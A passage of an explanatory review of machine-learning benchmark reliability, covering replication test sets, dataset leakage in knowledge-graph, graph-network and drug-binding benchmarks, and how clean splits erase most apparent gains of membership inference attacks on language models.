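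In the introduction to the 2026 study of leakage types, Roth still cites the drop of 11 to 14 points as evidence that repeated reuse of the ImageNet test set "had inflated the original measurements", an explanation Recht and colleagues argued against. Tuning could have raised every score equally, but on Engstrom and colleagues' estimate it could account for only about 3.6 points of the drop, unless the new images were easier in some other way. Roth's own experiments don't support the claim either. The benefit of picking the luckiest random seed had vanished by 5,000 rows of data, and the old ImageNet test set had 50,000 images. But Roth measured this on tabular data and leaves open whether it carries over to images.

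### The same experiment with reading questions

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) repeated the exercise for language in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. SQuAD is a benchmark in which a model reads a Wikipedia paragraph and marks the words that answer a question. The score, F1, measures the overlap with a reference answer from 0 to 100. Miller and colleagues took the June 2016 versions of 48 new articles from the list that the makers of SQuAD had used, and paid workers to write questions under the original instructions. They then ran more than 100 models, exactly as submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard, on the new questions.

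This time the scores themselves also changed little, by 1.5 points on average. The line relating new scores to old had a slope of 0.92, so a lead of ten points shrank to about nine, which is the direction tuning would predict. But the line was straight, whereas accumulated tuning should have bent it at the top. The researchers also answered about 1,000 questions from each test themselves. They scored 2.7 points lower on the new questions, a drop that tuning to SQuAD can't explain and that exactly matched the best model's.

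The procedure gave nearly the same scores on new Wikipedia articles, so Miller and colleagues could change the source of the text and attribute any further drop to that change. The models' scores fell by an average of 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon product reviews. Human scores fell by only 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0 points, so ambiguous questions alone could not explain the models' losses. SQuAD scores were a poor measure of reading in general, but the progress carried over to other kinds of text. XLNet-123, one of the best models, led an older one called BiDAF by 17.7 points on SQuAD and by 29.5 on the Amazon reviews.

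### A correction that raised every score

A revision can also raise models' scores together. FrontierMath is a set of hundreds of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch AI released a second version on 12 June. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, which together made up 42% of the original 350, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). Epoch AI wrote in *The Epoch Brief* (2026): "Model rankings on v2 are similar, but scores are higher across the board."

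Correcting wrong reference answers raises scores, because models that solve those problems get no credit until the answers are fixed, and their accuracy on them is close to zero. Suppose that 40% of a test has wrong reference answers, and that two models solve 60% and 80% of the sound problems. If they get no credit on the faulty ones, they score 36% and 48% on the old version. If they do equally well on the corrected problems, they score 60% and 80% on the new one, and the gain grows from 12 points to 20. The errors hid part of the progress but did not change the ranking. The effect of a correction will usually be smaller than this, because models can still get credit on some faulty problems.

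A correction may help only some models. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records repairs to two of the hardest problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, and regrading the saved answers gave credit to five models or settings, all from OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The other had an error in the question. Epoch gave the corrected question only to models that had already scored above 10%, and only two of them solved it, both versions of GPT-5.2. With 48 private problems in the tier, each is worth about two points. The June correction could have changed the rankings a lot, so the fact that they stayed similar is a finding about the models.

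### How far the stability of rankings extends

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, argues that when methods are tested on new data, their rankings usually hold even though their scores change. An accuracy of 83% applies only to one set of images, but a method that beats another on that set tends to beat it on other sets too. If he is right, a benchmark is mainly useful for comparing methods, and a drop in every method's score is no reason to retract a claim of progress.

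Salaudeen and Hardt tested the idea with ImageNot, a new image dataset that serves as an alternative to ImageNet. Recht and colleagues had kept the trained classifiers and changed only the test set, but Salaudeen and Hardt took six well-known learning algorithms that had each improved results on ImageNet and trained them on ImageNot. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that accuracy was much lower than on ImageNet, but the algorithms' ranking was stable and the gains were similar. This is stronger evidence for the methods than a new test set alone could give, because an algorithm that merely suited ImageNet's training images should have lost its advantage.

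Six famous algorithms are a favourable sample, however, because an algorithm that worked only on ImageNet would probably not have become famous. They also cover years of progress, and large differences are easier to reproduce than small ones. In their 2018 replication of CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues found that some classifiers with nearly the same score on the old test moved three or four places in the ranking on the new one. DARC fell from 96.6% to 89.5%, while Shake-Drop fell from 96.9% to 92.3%. New papers often claim an improvement of a few tenths of a point, and a stable ranking from AlexNet to PNASNet is little evidence about gains that small.

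The choice of metric can also affect how models rank. Freiesleben and Zezulka find that rankings on ImageNet are largely the same under several ways of counting a right answer. But switching to another metric changed the ranking of the models on 31% of Roth's 2,047 tabular datasets.

Gains near the top of a benchmark may also represent less progress than earlier ones. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) rescored classifiers on the old test images with new labels. Among the less accurate half of the classifiers, scores on the old and new labels rose together in a nearly straight line. Among the more accurate half, the link weakened, and several classifiers agreed with the new labels better than the original labels did. Since roughly a fifth of ImageNet's images have more than one plausible label, a late gain on the old labels may partly come from better guessing which one the original annotators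 chose.

Hardt's thesis is best supported when all the methods learn from the same training data. Miller and colleagues' collection included some models that did not. Three had trained on SQuAD's public development set, a separate set of questions that researchers use to tune their models, and only those three had scores on that set that were out of line with their scores on the hidden test. Delphi, which had trained on six question-answering datasets instead of one, did better on the Reddit and Amazon questions than any model trained only on SQuAD, and it was far above the line that predicted new scores from old ones. Many other models with extra training data stayed near the line. Companies now train language models on large private collections of text that differ between developers, so the order of models on one test is a less reliable guide to their order on another than it was for six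 algorithms that learned from the same pictures.

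## When did a cleaner split shrink the reported gains?

A leak between the training and test sets inflates the gain of a newer method if that method can use the leak better than the older one. The clearest examples come from fields where many test items have a close counterpart in the training set, such as the same fact stated in reverse, another copy of the same web page, or a nearly identical pairing of drug and protein. When researchers removed the counterparts and retrained the methods, those with the highest old scores often lost the most, and some fell below methods they had previously outscored.

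### Facts stored in both directions

A knowledge graph is a database of facts, each written as a triple of a head, a relation and a tail, such as (*A Room with a View*, directed by, James Ivory). Many facts are missing, so researchers train models to fill the gaps. In *link prediction*, a model receives a triple without its head or tail and ranks every entity in the graph as a possible answer. *Hits@10* is the percentage of these triples for which the right entity ranks in the top ten, and *Hits@1* is the percentage for which it ranks first. Researchers remove the other correct answers from the ranking before computing these scores, so a model isn't penalized for placing another film by the same director above the expected one.

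For years, researchers compared these models mostly on two datasets from 2013. FB15k has 592,213 triples from Freebase, a public database of general knowledge, and WN18 has triples from WordNet, a database of English words and how their meanings relate. FB15k's triples were split at random into training and test sets. But Freebase stored each new fact in both directions, so a test question could be who directed *A Room with a View* when the training set already listed the film among James Ivory's works. *Realistic Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Akrami, Saeef and colleagues, 2020) found that the training set contained the reverse of 70.3% of the test facts in FB15k and 93% in WN18.

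Toutanova and Chen pointed out the problem in 2015, but many researchers kept using both datasets. In *Convolutional 2D Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, Dettmers, Minervini and colleagues (2017) suggested this might be because nobody had measured how severe it was. They built a shortcut-only baseline that checks, for each pair of relations, whether the facts of one usually appear in reverse under the other. If so, it answers a test question by looking up the reversed fact. Otherwise, it ranks the answer at random.

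On FB15k this rule reached a Hits@1 of 65.8%, compared with 59.9% for ComplEx, a well-known neural model, and 55.8% for ConvE, the researchers' own model. On WN18 it beat every model in their comparison. Its Hits@10 on FB15k was 66.0%, compared with 85.4% for the best model, because the rule can only guess when there is no reversed fact. The learned models could therefore do something more than reverse facts. In 2020, Akrami and colleagues tried a similar rule with a looser threshold and got a Hits@1 of 71.6% on FB15k, close to the 73.8% of the best neural model they ran.

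Toutanova and Chen had already made a revised version, FB15k-237, by taking the 401 most common relations and keeping only one of each redundant pair, which left 237. They also removed every test question whose two entities were linked by any relation in the training set. Dettmers and colleagues made WN18RR from WN18 by keeping one relation of each reversed pair. The inversion rule's Hits@1 fell to 0.7% on FB15k-237 but was still 35% on WN18RR, which retains symmetric relations such as "similar to". About a third of WN18RR's test facts still have their reverse in the training set.

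The table gives Hits@10 for seven methods that Akrami and colleagues ran on both versions of FB15k. TransE, the oldest neural model in the table, gives each entity a position in space and each relation a shift, so that the head's position plus the shift should land near the tail. The five models below it combine heads, relations and tails in more complex ways. AMIE searches the training set for if-then rules and is not a neural model.

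| Method | FB15k | FB15k-237 | Lead over TransE on FB15k | Lead over TransE on FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 62.4 | 47.5 | | |
| DistMult | 71.4 | 41.8 | 9.0 | −5.7 |
| ComplEx | 72.7 | 42.3 | 10.3 | −5.2 |
| ConvE | 85.6 | 48.1 | 23.2 | 0.6 |
| RotatE | 88.1 | 53.2 | 25.7 | 5.7 |
| TuckER | 89.1 | 53.9 | 26.7 | 6.4 |
| AMIE | 88.1 | 47.7 | 25.7 | 0.2 |

From FB15k to FB15k-237, TransE lost 15 points and the other models lost between 29 and 41. ConvE's lead over TransE nearly vanished, and TuckER kept about a quarter of its lead. The gain in errors shrank similarly, with TuckER missing 71% fewer answers than TransE on FB15k and 12% fewer on FB15k-237. TuckER's improvement was real but much smaller than it had appeared on FB15k.

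### Where the newer models won

Akrami and colleagues suspected that the newer models had improved mostly on leaked facts. They took the test facts on which each model beat TransE and counted how many had a reverse or a duplicate in the training set. On FB15k, when they counted only answers ranked first, the share was 91% to 95%, depending on the model.

Most test facts had such a counterpart, so these percentages have to be compared with the overall rate. The counts that Akrami and colleagues give for each kind of counterpart imply that 70% to 78% of all FB15k test facts had one. The first-place wins were therefore clearly concentrated on leaked facts. But if any improvement in rank counts as a win, the share of wins on leaked facts is only 78% to 86%, not much above the overall rate. On WN18 the shares are 94% to 99%, which reveals little because 93% of all its test facts had a reverse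 in training.

The design of the models offers a likely explanation. DistMult represents the head, the relation and the tail as lists of numbers. It multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the products:

score = *h*₁*r*₁*t*₁ + *h*₂*r*₂*t*₂ + …

Swapping the head and the tail leaves DistMult's sum unchanged. Once the model has learned that James Ivory and the film belong together under one relation, giving the reversed relation similar numbers is enough to score the test fact highly too. TransE has more trouble with a director of many films. The director's position plus the shift should land on all the films, which pulls them towards the same point and makes it hard to pick out one. This probably helps explain why TransE's Hits@1 on FB15k was only 26.9%, against TuckER's 72.9%.

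A leak doesn't always favour the newer models. Dettmers and colleagues had recommended another dataset, YAGO3-10, partly because their inversion rule scored only about 2% on it, but that rule could detect only reversed facts. Akrami and colleagues found that two relations, "is affiliated to" and "plays for", made up about 65% of the training facts and mostly linked the same pairs, so about half of the test facts had a duplicate in training. After they removed the duplicates, Hits@10 fell by 34 to 37 points for all six neural models, including TransE. The models were within 4 points of each other before the revision and within 5 points afterwards, so the leak had greatly inflated their scores but hardly affected the gains.

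The leak also doesn't account for the whole drop on FB15k-237. ConvE's Hits@10 was 61.2% on the FB15k test facts that had no redundant counterpart anywhere in the dataset, and 48.1% on FB15k-237. Deleting the redundant test facts would therefore have lowered its score by about 24 points, while the full revision lowered it by 37. The revision also cut the training set from 483,142 facts to 272,115 and changed the test questions. Akrami and colleagues warn that it may have removed useful evidence as well. For example, people often die where they were born, but birthplace and place of death are different facts.

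### How much of the lead was a weak baseline?

In a table in *Knowledge Graph Embedding with Entity Neighbors and Deep Memory Network* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2019), ComplEx leads TransE in Hits@10 by almost 20 points on FB15k (84.0 to 64.3) but by only 0.4 on FB15k-237 (42.8 to 42.4). However, the ComplEx scores do not seem to come from one experiment. The FB15k scores match those that ComplEx's creators had published, and the FB15k-237 scores match those from Dettmers and colleagues, who trained ComplEx themselves. The change in the lead therefore mixes the effect of the cleaner split with that of a different training set-up.

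These models' scores depend heavily on how they are trained. TransE had a Hits@10 of 47.1 on FB15k in its original 2013 paper, and later researchers got 62 to 64 from the same design. ComplEx was 37 points ahead of the original figure, but only 20 points ahead of the better-trained TransE in Wang and colleagues' table. So even before the leak was removed, nearly half of the lead calculated from the original papers was due to a poorly trained baseline. DistMult's scores varied even more, from 57.7 in its original paper to 71.4 and 82.8 in two implementations tested by Akrami and colleagues.

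This affects their study's most striking claim, that ComplEx beats TransE on FB15k, 83.2 to 62.4, but trails it on FB15k-237, 42.3 to 47.5. The 83.2 comes from an implementation for which they give no FB15k-237 score. The score of the ComplEx implementation they ran on both datasets fell from 72.7 to 42.3, as the table above shows. They also used the settings that came with the published code, without searching for the best ones for each model. With more careful training, ComplEx might well have matched or beaten TransE on FB15k-237.

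For *Bringing Light Into the Dark*, Ali, Berrendorf and colleagues (2020) rewrote 21 models in a single software package and tested them on four datasets, using 24,804 GPU hours. They varied the model's scoring formula, the training approach, the loss function (the error measure that training minimises), and whether the model learns an explicit reverse of every relation. All four affected the results, and several older designs could compete with the newest ones when configured carefully. This gives good reason to think that researchers had credited new scoring formulas with some gains that came from the training recipe.

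Unequal tuning cannot explain everything, though. Akrami and colleagues' scores for RotatE and TuckER are within a point of the published ones on both datasets, so a careless rerun did not cause either model's drop. Both models' leads over TransE shrank by about 20 points on identical code, and better tuning of TransE would only have reduced the remaining leads. There is good evidence that the leak inflated these gains, but much weaker evidence that ComplEx or DistMult is really worse than TransE.

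### Squirrel and Chameleon

The second case concerns *graph neural networks*, which classify the nodes of a network by combining each node's own features with those of its neighbours. This works well when linked nodes tend to be alike, such as scientific papers that cite others in the same field. In other networks, linked nodes tend to differ, as when fraudsters send payments mostly to honest people. Many researchers believed standard graph networks fail on such data and designed special ones for it.

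Researchers tested most of these designs on the same six datasets, including Squirrel and Chameleon. In both, the nodes are English Wikipedia articles, the links are hyperlinks between them, and the features record which nouns an article contains. A model has to predict which of five traffic bands an article falls into. *A Critical Look at the Evaluation of GNNs under Heterophily* (Platonov, Diskin and colleagues, 2023) reported that many nodes had exactly the same monthly traffic and neighbours. In Chameleon, one group of 92 nodes all had monthly traffic of 14,480 and the same 18 neighbours. Such duplicates made up 57% of Squirrel and 61% of Chameleon.

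Because the split was random, members of one group landed in both the training and test sets. A model could find a training node with the same neighbours as a test node and copy its label. Platonov and colleagues removed the duplicates, retrained 17 models and compared their accuracy with that on the original data. GCN, in the first row, is a standard graph network, and the models in the other four rows are special designs.

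| Method | Squirrel, original (%) | Squirrel, filtered (%) | Chameleon, original (%) | Chameleon, filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 39.1 | 39.5 | 50.2 | 40.9 |
| FSGNN | 68.9 | 35.9 | 77.9 | 40.6 |
| GloGNN | 61.2 | 35.1 | 70.0 | 25.9 |
| JacobiConv | 46.2 | 29.7 | 68.3 | 39.0 |
| FAGCN | 47.6 | 41.1 | 64.2 | 41.9 |

Before filtering, FSGNN was the best of the 17 models on both datasets, about 30 points ahead of GCN on Squirrel and 28 on Chameleon. After filtering, it was 3.6 points behind GCN on Squirrel and level with it on Chameleon. The ranking of the 17 models changed almost completely. The Spearman correlation between their published ranks before and after filtering is 0.22 for Squirrel and 0.18 for Chameleon, where 1 means the rankings are identical and about 0 means they are unrelated.

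The new ranking is not reliable either. Thirteen of the 17 models scored between 37.7% and 41.9% on filtered Chameleon, and each of these scores typically varied by 2.5 to 4.5 points. FSGNN's fall to fourth place there means little, since it trails the winner by only 1.3 points. The loss of its old 28-point lead over GCN is much more certain.

The size of a model's drop in the table is weak evidence that it exploited the duplicates, because the filtered scores are so close together that the drop depends almost entirely on the old score. Two versions of one network provide better evidence. ResNet, which sees an article's nouns but no links, scored 33.9% on the original Squirrel and 36.6% after filtering. ResNet+adj also receives the list of each node's neighbours, which is the information needed to recognise a duplicate, and its score fell from 65.5% to 38.4%. The list of neighbours added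 about 32 points with the duplicates present and about 2 without them.

### Later results on the filtered graphs

Banihashem, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation*, ran the same models on the original and filtered versions of Squirrel and Chameleon. ACM-GCN and GREAD, two of the special designs, beat GCN on both versions of both datasets, but ACM-GCN's lead on Squirrel shrank from 24 points to 1, and GREAD's from 28 points to 6. On Chameleon, GREAD's lead shrank from 28 points to 8. The ranking of these baselines barely changed, even though most of the reported gain disappeared. GREAD's remaining lead is several times its standard error, so that design probably does help.

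Their own model gained the most relative to the others. It passes information between neighbours by a fixed formula and trains only the classifier at the end. On the original data its best version trailed GREAD by 16 points on Squirrel and 14 on Chameleon, but on the filtered data it led by 3.6 and 1.4 points. Even the plainest version, which has no non-linear step in the formula, went from 12 points behind ACM-GCN on Squirrel to 4.5 points ahead, because it lost only about a point when the duplicates were removed.

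The small lead over GREAD may be partly luck. Banihashem and colleagues tried up to 288 settings for each rival, but 288 for each of 23 versions of their own model. The best of that many attempts can gain a point or so by chance.

Results on the filtered data have raised doubts about whether the links help at all. Hoffmann, Galke and Scherp (2025), in *Gumbel-MPNN*, tuned seven models on the filtered versions. On Squirrel, a plain neural network that ignores the links did best, with 39.95% against 37.4% for the best graph network. On Chameleon, their own graph network did best, with 42.0% against the plain network's 37.7%. The standard GCN design scored 35.5% on filtered Squirrel in their study, 34.8% in Banihashem and colleagues' and 39.5% in Platonov and colleagues'. This 4.7-point spread between studies is larger than most of the differences that researchers now report between methods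 on this dataset.

The filtered graphs have only 2,223 and 890 nodes, and Platonov and colleagues also collected new graphs from several domains in which linked nodes tend to differ. On these, the standard graph neural networks almost always beat the specialised ones. One idea from the specialised designs, keeping a node's own features separate from those of its neighbours, consistently improved the standard networks. The field had made some progress, but it came from this one adjustment and not from most of the architectures that had ranked highest.

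### A filter for drug binding

A drug works by attaching to a protein, so drug designers want to predict how strongly a given molecule will bind. PDBbind is a database of three-dimensional structures, each showing a small molecule, called the *ligand*, in a pocket of a protein, along with the measured binding strength. Researchers train models on PDBbind and usually test them on CASF-2016, a benchmark of 285 such pairs. They report the correlation between predicted and measured strengths, which is 1 for a perfect match, and the typical error in pK units, where one unit is a tenfold difference in binding strength.

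Some models had scored about as well when researchers deleted the protein or the ligand from the input. In *Resolving data bias improves generalization in binding affinity prediction*, Graber, Stockinger and colleagues (2025) therefore compared every protein-ligand pair in the training set with every pair in the test set. They measured similarity in protein shape, ligand chemistry and the ligand's position in the pocket. They found nearly 600 matches, involving 49% of the test pairs.

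Their revised training set, PDBbind CleanSplit, comes from a filter that compares training pairs with test pairs. The filter keeps a training pair if its measured strength differs clearly from that of the test pair. Among the rest, it deletes pairs with a nearly identical ligand, then pairs whose protein, ligand and binding position all resemble those of the test pair. These steps removed only 4% of the training data. Graber and colleagues removed another 7.8% to thin out the many near-repeats within the training set, because they suspected that repetition encourages models to memorise.

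To test how well matching alone predicts binding strength, Graber and colleagues wrote a program that finds the five most similar training pairs and averages their binding strengths. Its correlation was 0.716 when it used the original training set and 0.653 when it used CleanSplit. For a second program that compared only the ligands, the correlation fell from 0.707 to 0.625. Graber and colleagues call these drops dramatic, but a correlation of 0.65 is still substantial for a program that does not model how molecules bind, and it shows that much of the benchmark remains predictable from similar examples.

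The first step of the filter also makes the drops harder to interpret. Of the training pairs that resemble a test pair, the filter deletes those with about the same binding strength and keeps those with a different one. Graber and colleagues do this on purpose, since models can learn a lot from cases where a small chemical change has a large effect. But the similar pairs left in the training set are then unusually poor predictors of the test answers. A filter that ignored the measured strengths would have left a mix of good and poor predictors. Part of the lookup programs' loss may therefore come from how the filter selects pairs, and a learned model that relies on similar cases would lose accuracy for the same reason.

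Graber and colleagues then wanted to retrain the leading neural models on CleanSplit, but this was practically impossible for most of them because the code, instructions or data were missing. They retrained two, Pafnucy and GenScore. Pafnucy dates from 2018, and newer models had long overtaken it. When they trained it on the 2020 version of PDBbind, its error fell to 1.046, the lowest anyone had reported on the full CASF-2016 test. When they trained it on CleanSplit instead, its accuracy dropped almost to the level of the lookup program, whose error was about 1.65. GenScore, a more recent model that treats the structure as a graph, lost much less accuracy.

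Pafnucy's brief return to first place suggests that a high score on the original split depended partly on how many near-matches the training set contained. The filter removed about 12% of the training data, which would lower scores somewhat on its own, but probably not enough to bring the best model in the comparison down to the level of a lookup. Because the two models' scores dropped by different amounts, their order on the original split was a poor guide to which one had learned more about binding. Only two models were retrained, so it is unclear how many of the other published gains would remain after the same filtering.

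Graber and colleagues also present their own model, GEMS, a graph network that takes part of its input from language models trained on other data. It kept its high accuracy when trained on CleanSplit. When they removed the protein from its input, its predictions became inaccurate, so it was not just remembering which ligands bind strongly. This test is better evidence than a score alone. But the same team built the filter and could develop GEMS with CleanSplit in mind, whereas the designers of Pafnucy and GenScore had worked with the old data.

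Dettmers and colleagues were in a similar position with WN18RR. They reported that their own model, ConvE, had the best Hits@10 on the dataset they had just revised, with 52 against 51 for ComplEx. When Akrami and colleagues ran the models independently, ConvE scored 50.4 and the much older TransE scored 51.0. GEMS may fare better, since its advantage on CleanSplit is larger than one point, but retraining by another group would be stronger evidence than any further test by its creators.

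### Is matching an ability too?

One could defend the old scores by arguing that recognising duplicates is also an ability. FSGNN and ResNet+adj picked up a pattern in the neighbours that GCN largely missed, without being designed to look for it. If the duplicates were a feature of the real world, a method that uses them would be better.

Whether this defence works depends on where the duplicates come from. Those in Squirrel and Chameleon look like an accident of data collection. For almost every group, Platonov and colleagues found one node with the same traffic and outgoing links that also had some incoming links. They suspect that this node is the real article and that the others should not be in the data. Wikipedia does not have 92 articles with identical traffic and identical links, so being able to spot such duplicates would not help anyone predict real traffic.

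The reversed facts in FB15k fail for a different reason. They are correct and belong in the database, but Freebase recorded both directions at the same time, so no one needs to predict a fact whose reverse is already in the graph, as Akrami and colleagues point out. They distinguish this from relations that are merely correlated, where one fact may be known long before the other and a prediction could be useful.

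The defence is much stronger for drug binding. Chemists often spend years modifying one molecule to fit one protein, and they have measurements for dozens of close relatives of the next candidate. They need a model that estimates the new molecule's binding strength from those relatives, so the old split may be the more realistic test for them. CleanSplit suits a team with a new protein and no measurements. Kapoor and Narayanan's rule for overlapping patients also applies here, so the overlap is a fault only if the claim concerns cases without it. Most papers in this field made the broader claim that their models could predict binding for new drugs and proteins, and Pafnucy's original score was far too high as a measure of that ability.

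## When did a cleaner test leave almost nothing of the reported results?

In the graph and drug-binding cases, the methods kept part of their scores after the repair. *Membership inference* methods, which try to find out whether a language model was trained on a particular text, mostly did not. On benchmarks without the usual shortcut, most published methods did hardly better than guessing.

A text from the training data is a *member*, and any other text is a *non-member*. Developers rarely disclose their training data, so people who suspect that a company used their work have to infer it from the model's outputs. Sun and Cai (2026), in *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the example of The New York Times, which is suing OpenAI and Microsoft. Privacy researchers call the methods *attacks* because they worry about medical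 records and other personal data. A reliable attack could also reveal whether a benchmark's test questions were in a model's training data.

A language model assigns a probability to every next word, and training raises the probabilities it gives to the words in its training texts. The simplest attack, Loss, averages the negative logarithm of these probabilities over a text and takes a low average, or loss, as a sign that the model trained on the text. But plain, repetitive text has a low loss whether or not the model trained on it. Zlib corrects for this by dividing the loss by the size of the compressed text, and reference-based attacks subtract the loss of a second model. Min-K% uses only the least probable words in the text. ReCaLL puts other text in front of the passage and measures how the probabilities change.

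### How researchers score an attack

Researchers usually report the *AUC*, the area under a curve that plots members found against false alarms. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

The other common measure is the share of members an attack finds when its threshold is set to wrongly flag a fixed share of non-members, say 5%. Guessing would also find 5% of members. This measure matters more for accusations. Suppose a publisher owns 10,000 articles and a model trained on 1,000 of them. An attack that finds 43% of members at that threshold would flag 430 articles correctly and 450 wrongly.

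### Old members and new non-members

To test an attack on a small model, researchers can train the model on a random half of a collection and use the other half as non-members. This costs too much for large language models, so researchers usually assemble the two groups after training, using what they know about the model. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark from 2023, takes its members from Wikipedia event pages created before 2017 and its non-members from event pages created after 1 January 2023. A model trained between those dates cannot have trained on the non-members, and it probably trained on the members.

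The labels are mostly right, but the two groups of passages also differ in age. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) wrote a program that extracts the dates in each passage and guesses "member" if the latest is before 2023. At a 5% false positive rate, it found 52.3% of the members, while the best published attack found 43.2%. They then trained a classifier on 80% of the passages, using only which words each one contained. On the remaining passages, it found 94.7% of the members at the same false positive rate.

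Neither program used a language model, so both are baselines that rely only on shortcuts. Das and colleagues call them "blind" and built similar ones for seven more benchmarks, one of which consists of image captions.

| Benchmark | Measure | Best published attack | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Members found at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
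| Temporal Wiki | AUC | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| Temporal arXiv | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| arXiv, all earlier papers against one month | Members found at 1% false positives | 5.9% | 10.6% |
| arXiv, one month against the next | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| LAION-MI (image captions) | Members found at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg books | Members found at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

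Some of these differences are tiny, and the baseline's lead on consecutive months of arXiv papers could easily be chance. The comparison also slightly favours the baselines, because most of the blind classifiers learned from labelled examples of the same benchmark and many of the attacks did not. Even so, if a program without access to the model scores well above chance, a similar score from an attack is no evidence that the attack extracted anything from the model.

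Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, audited six benchmarks with a bag-of-words classifier, which counts words and ignores their order. Its AUC was 0.99 on WikiMIA, where years were the most useful words, and 0.94 on BookMIA, a set of book excerpts. It was 0.69 and 0.60 on two sets of arXiv papers and abstracts, and 0.61 on Stack Exchange questions and answers. By then, at least ten new attacks had relied on benchmarks of this kind.

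The sixth benchmark, built from Project Gutenberg books, came from Meeus's earlier work. The team had foreseen the problem and restricted both groups to books first published between 1850 and 1910. The classifier still separated them almost perfectly, because the site had changed the standard text it adds to each book. Even after the researchers cut the first and last 10% of every book, the AUC was 0.89. Books that went online later had less old formatting and fewer racial slurs.

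### What remained after a random split

A blind baseline shows that a shortcut exists, but the attacks may not have used it. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested this by changing only the non-members. They used the Pythia models, which were trained on a public text collection called the Pile. The Pile's test set was chosen at random, so its training and test texts cover the same period.

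On Wikipedia articles from this random split, the reference-based attack had an AUC of 0.579 against the largest, 12-billion-parameter model. When Duan and colleagues replaced the non-members with articles from August 2023 onwards, its AUC rose to 0.796, and the Loss attack's rose from 0.516 to 0.680. About three quarters of the reference-based attack's advantage over guessing in the second test therefore came from using newer non-members.

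This could do real harm in a copyright dispute. The disputed articles are all older than the model, and an attack that is sensitive to an article's age would tend to flag them whether or not the model was trained on them.

In the random split, no attack on any model reached an AUC of 0.6 on any of the seven kinds of text except GitHub code, where the best reached about 0.7. The GitHub result is doubtful because Duan and colleagues had removed non-members that overlapped heavily with the training data, and so much code repeats that the remaining non-members were unusual. On their released version of the data, the bag-of-words classifier of Meeus and colleagues got an AUC of 0.68 on GitHub code without using a language model.

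Meeus and colleagues then ran eleven attacks, some of them variants of each other, on a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, using the six other kinds of text. The AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.54. They conclude that no attack did significantly better than guessing, which is slightly too strong, because a reference-based attack scored above 0.5 on all six, by 0.024 on average. Duan and colleagues had also found this type of attack to be the best overall. It probably picks up a signal, but one far too weak to reveal much about a single text.

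### CheckMIABench

The Pile's random split has a subtle flaw, because its makers removed repeated documents but not jointly from both halves. If both copies of a rare document land in the training half, one gets deleted, but if both land in the test half, both stay. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the order of training. Developers shuffle the whole collection before training starts and save copies of the model, called *checkpoints*, along the way. For any checkpoint in the first pass through the data, the texts already used are members and the texts still to come are non-members, and the shuffling makes the two groups alike.

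For the Pythia models, Wang and colleagues used the checkpoint from step 97,000, shortly before the first pass through the training data ended at about step 98,500. They also tested OLMo 7B, an open model from another developer. Four blind baselines had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505 on the two collections, close to chance, so this split has no obvious shortcut.

The table compares five attacks on Pythia models with about one billion parameters. The WikiMIA scores come from Sun and Cai, who ran these attacks for comparison with their own. The other scores come from Wang and colleagues.

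| Attack | AUC on WikiMIA | AUC on CheckMIABench |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.588 | 0.513 |
| Zlib | 0.616 | 0.500 |
| Min-K% | 0.596 | 0.502 |
| Min-K%++ | 0.625 | 0.498 |
| ReCaLL | 0.765 | 0.487 |

The typical chance error in the last column is 0.013, so none of those scores differs reliably from 0.5. ReCaLL's lead of 0.177 over Loss on WikiMIA looked like a large advance, but ReCaLL is slightly behind Loss on the clean split. The gains between methods therefore disappeared along with the above-chance scores. The texts and the exact versions of the models also differ between the columns, but a change in the model is unlikely to have removed every difference between methods.

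Wang and colleagues tested six attacks on five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and no AUC was significantly above 0.5. MoPe, which slightly disturbs the model's weights and measures the effect on the loss, had the best result at a low false-positive rate. At 1% false positives, it found 2.5% of the members in the smallest model, or 25 texts out of 1,000 where guessing would find 10, and 0.6% in the largest. On OLMo 7B, ReCaLL had the highest AUC, 0.521, also within the range of chance.

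These six did not include a reference-based attack, the type that had done best on the random split. They also covered only models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained mostly on English web text.

### Is the clean setting too hard?

The clean splits invalidate the earlier evidence, but they don't prove that membership is undetectable. Duan and colleagues say detection is hard in this setting partly because a large language model usually goes through its training data only about once, and has so much of it that a single text leaves little trace. When they tested models that had trained on the same data several times, the attacks improved steadily with each pass.

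Non-members can also contain text that the model did train on, such as quotations and boilerplate. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Pile's Wikipedia test articles also occur in its training data, and for GitHub the share is 76.9%. To make the task fairer, Duan and colleagues kept only non-members with at most 20% overlap, and the AUC of one attack on biomedical papers rose from 0.512 to 0.792. But this filter selects unusual texts, which brought back a shortcut. Meeus and colleagues got an AUC of 0.783 on the filtered papers with their bag of words.

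Membership is easier to detect when a passage is repeated in the training data. Meeus and colleagues tested attacks on artificial passages that researchers had planted in the training data of CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters. The best attack had an AUC of 0.70 on passages planted 1,000 times, but only 0.54 on passages planted ten times, which was no better than the blind baseline.

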